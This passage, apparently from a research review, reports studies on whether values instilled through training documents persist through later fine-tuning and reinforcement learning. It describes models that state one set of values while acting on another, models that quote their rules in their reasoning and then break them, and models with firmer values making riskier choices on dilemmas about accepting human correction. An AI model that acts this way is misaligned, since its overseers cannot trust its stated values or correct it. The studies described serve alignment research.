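In conversation, the model that now mostly ignored the charter could still describe the charter's rules, and it stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before. A developer who tested it only by asking about its values would have missed the change in its behavior.

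The model may have been right to switch. Hiring the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 examples, whereas the charter fits only 98% of them, so a learner looking for one rule should choose profit. But the effect of the documents also mostly disappeared with a more balanced mixture, in which 80% of the examples fitted both principles, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. This is a practical problem because post-training data for real assistants probably contain some examples that conflict with the developer's principles.

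The contrary examples also made the model more sensitive to price. Before, it followed the charter about as often whether the charter's crew cost slightly more or much more than the cheapest one. Afterwards, it followed the charter less often as the price difference grew.

The researchers found that increasing the documents from 1 million to 1 billion tokens gave little protection, and that what the later examples showed mattered much more.

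### Rules that the examples never demonstrate

Developers hope that documents will teach a model how to act in situations that later training doesn't cover. Baines and colleagues tested this with the seven charter rules that can determine which crew to choose. This time, all the sample decisions followed the charter even when it conflicted with profit, but only five of the rules ever determined the choice. The documents covered the other two, including the limit on voyages per week, but no sample decision depended on them.

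On cases that depended on those two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose the right crew 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained on unrelated text instead of the documents. For a smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents helped less when the researchers removed worked examples of the two rules and left only descriptions.

The result was worse with "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". The documents described all its unusual rules, but the later examples demonstrated only half of them. As the models trained on these examples, they followed the other rules less and less. This may be because examples that never use a rule teach a model that the rule is unnecessary.

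### Training with rewards

In the experiments described so far, Baines and colleagues trained their models on sample decisions. They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 for correct decisions in cases where both principles gave the same answer.

After training on sample decisions, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points. After training with rewards, the increase was only 8 points when the model answered without written reasoning. In this second case, models with and without the documents both preferred profit slightly more than half the time.

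When the model reasoned in writing, the documents had a moderate benefit, and reinforcement learning reduced that benefit only slightly. But the model often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it, and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

OpenAI also found that the effects of its documents tended to disappear after reasoning training, whereas Anthropic's constitution documents still helped after reinforcement learning.

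The ship experiments have important limits. The researchers ran most conditions only once, and used about a tenth as many tokens of instruction training as Olmo 3's makers did. The researchers also expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones copied for the experiments. Assigning crews by a fixed procedure is also quite different from being honest or kind, which are traits described in millions of a model's other training documents.

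### Introducing values from the start

Minder and colleagues tested whether values last better when a model learns them from the start. They added moral reflections to a tenth of their pretraining documents. Another model wrote each reflection after reading part of the document, following a constitution that the researchers had written. A classifier had flagged half of the selected text as harmful, and the other half was ordinary. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, so they made up about 0.55% of the training text.

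The comparison between early and late insertion was unusually careful, because both models encountered the same reflections and went through the same post-training.

The advantage of early insertion on unfamiliar dilemmas grew from about 4 points in the smaller model to 19 in the larger one. But the larger model also trained on five times as much text, so either its size or the extra text could explain the increase. Two scales are also too few to conclude that the advantage would keep growing.

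The early reflections also seem to have changed the larger model's priorities. In its choices, truthfulness and justice ranked highest of 16 values, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the models with late reflections or none.

The one worrying exception was on dilemmas about whether an AI should accept correction from humans, where the model trained without any reflections made the fewest risky choices. A model with firmer values might be more likely to resist people's attempts to change them, although these dilemmas were only one category of a larger test.

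### Why post-training has to match

The early reflections had little effect on their own. At the end of pretraining, the larger model with early reflections made risky choices 2.8 points less often than the ordinary model. After both models trained on answers that followed the same constitution and included similar first-person reflections, the gap was 18.2 points. When Minder and colleagues instead trained the models on the original answers from public datasets, the early reflections did not give the model this advantage on the dilemmas.

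The early reflections therefore seem to have worked mainly by changing what the model learned from post-training, much as the charter documents changed what models learned from ambiguous decisions. Another test suggests that some of what the model learned in pretraining carried over too. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited those articles about a fifth as often as it did after full post-training, while the ordinary model never cited them.

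Minder and colleagues then trained the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples. All became worse at following the constitution and made riskier choices in the dilemmas, but those with early reflections still did better than the others.

Refusals were much less durable. The rate at which the models complied with plainly harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections didn't clearly protect against this. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training prevented most of the damage in every model. A developer can therefore preserve good conduct with fairly little extra training by repeating some of the original examples, but can't make customers do the same when they fine-tune the model themselves. The study didn't include reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether the early advantage would survive it.

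### Why do the studies disagree about timing?

Minder and colleagues found that reflections added late in training were no better than ordinary training on the dilemmas. But Tice and colleagues found that documents added only in the final stage of pretraining worked as well after post-training as documents added throughout.

Much of this may be because the documents by Tice and colleagues closely resembled the test questions and the reflections did not. The effects of training on comments on ordinary web pages may need more time or a wider range of contexts to carry over to dilemmas about AI.

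The choice of test also matters, since late reflections did help models refuse harmful requests. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into refusals and inserted a warning label into harmful text. They introduced this material after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining and found that the best timing depended on how they generated a model's answers.

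When the models generated text in the usual way, the safest were those that started on the safety material after 20% or 60% of training. The least safe were those trained only on safe text, without any of this material. When the researchers used a method that avoids any continuation likely to lead to the warning label, starting at the beginning worked best. A later start also meant less safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

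A test straight after training can also miss an advantage that appears later. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed different amounts of text about music into pretraining, then trained every model on the same music text until it stopped improving. By then, the models predicted such text almost equally well. After further training on chemistry, those pretrained on more of the music text had lost less of that ability.

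When Feng and colleagues fixed the total amount of music text, using some in pretraining and saving some for later worked best. Their models were small, with up to a billion parameters, and they measured how well the models predicted text rather than how they behaved. But *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites safety studies with a similar pattern, in which behaviours that models acquired in pretraining were hard to remove in post-training. Tice and colleagues compared the effects of early and late documents right after post-training, so they could have missed an advantage of early documents.

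Model size also matters, but larger or more capable models don't always respond more. In the ship task, no amount of documents affected a model with 4 billion parameters, while larger models responded. Yet documents had less effect on OpenAI's model than on the far less capable models of Tice and colleagues.

The content of later training probably explains more. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded much the same conduct that its documents encouraged, and the post-training by Minder and colleagues used the same constitution as their reflections, so in both cases later training supported the earlier lesson. The effects weakened after training on chemistry problems and ordinary instructions, which neither supported nor contradicted the lesson. Training on the 164 contrary decisions in the ship task reversed the model's behaviour. But Baines and colleagues added their documents only after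 pretraining, and Minder and colleagues didn't train their models on examples that contradicted the constitution. So none of these studies shows whether values introduced from the start would survive a small number of contrary examples.
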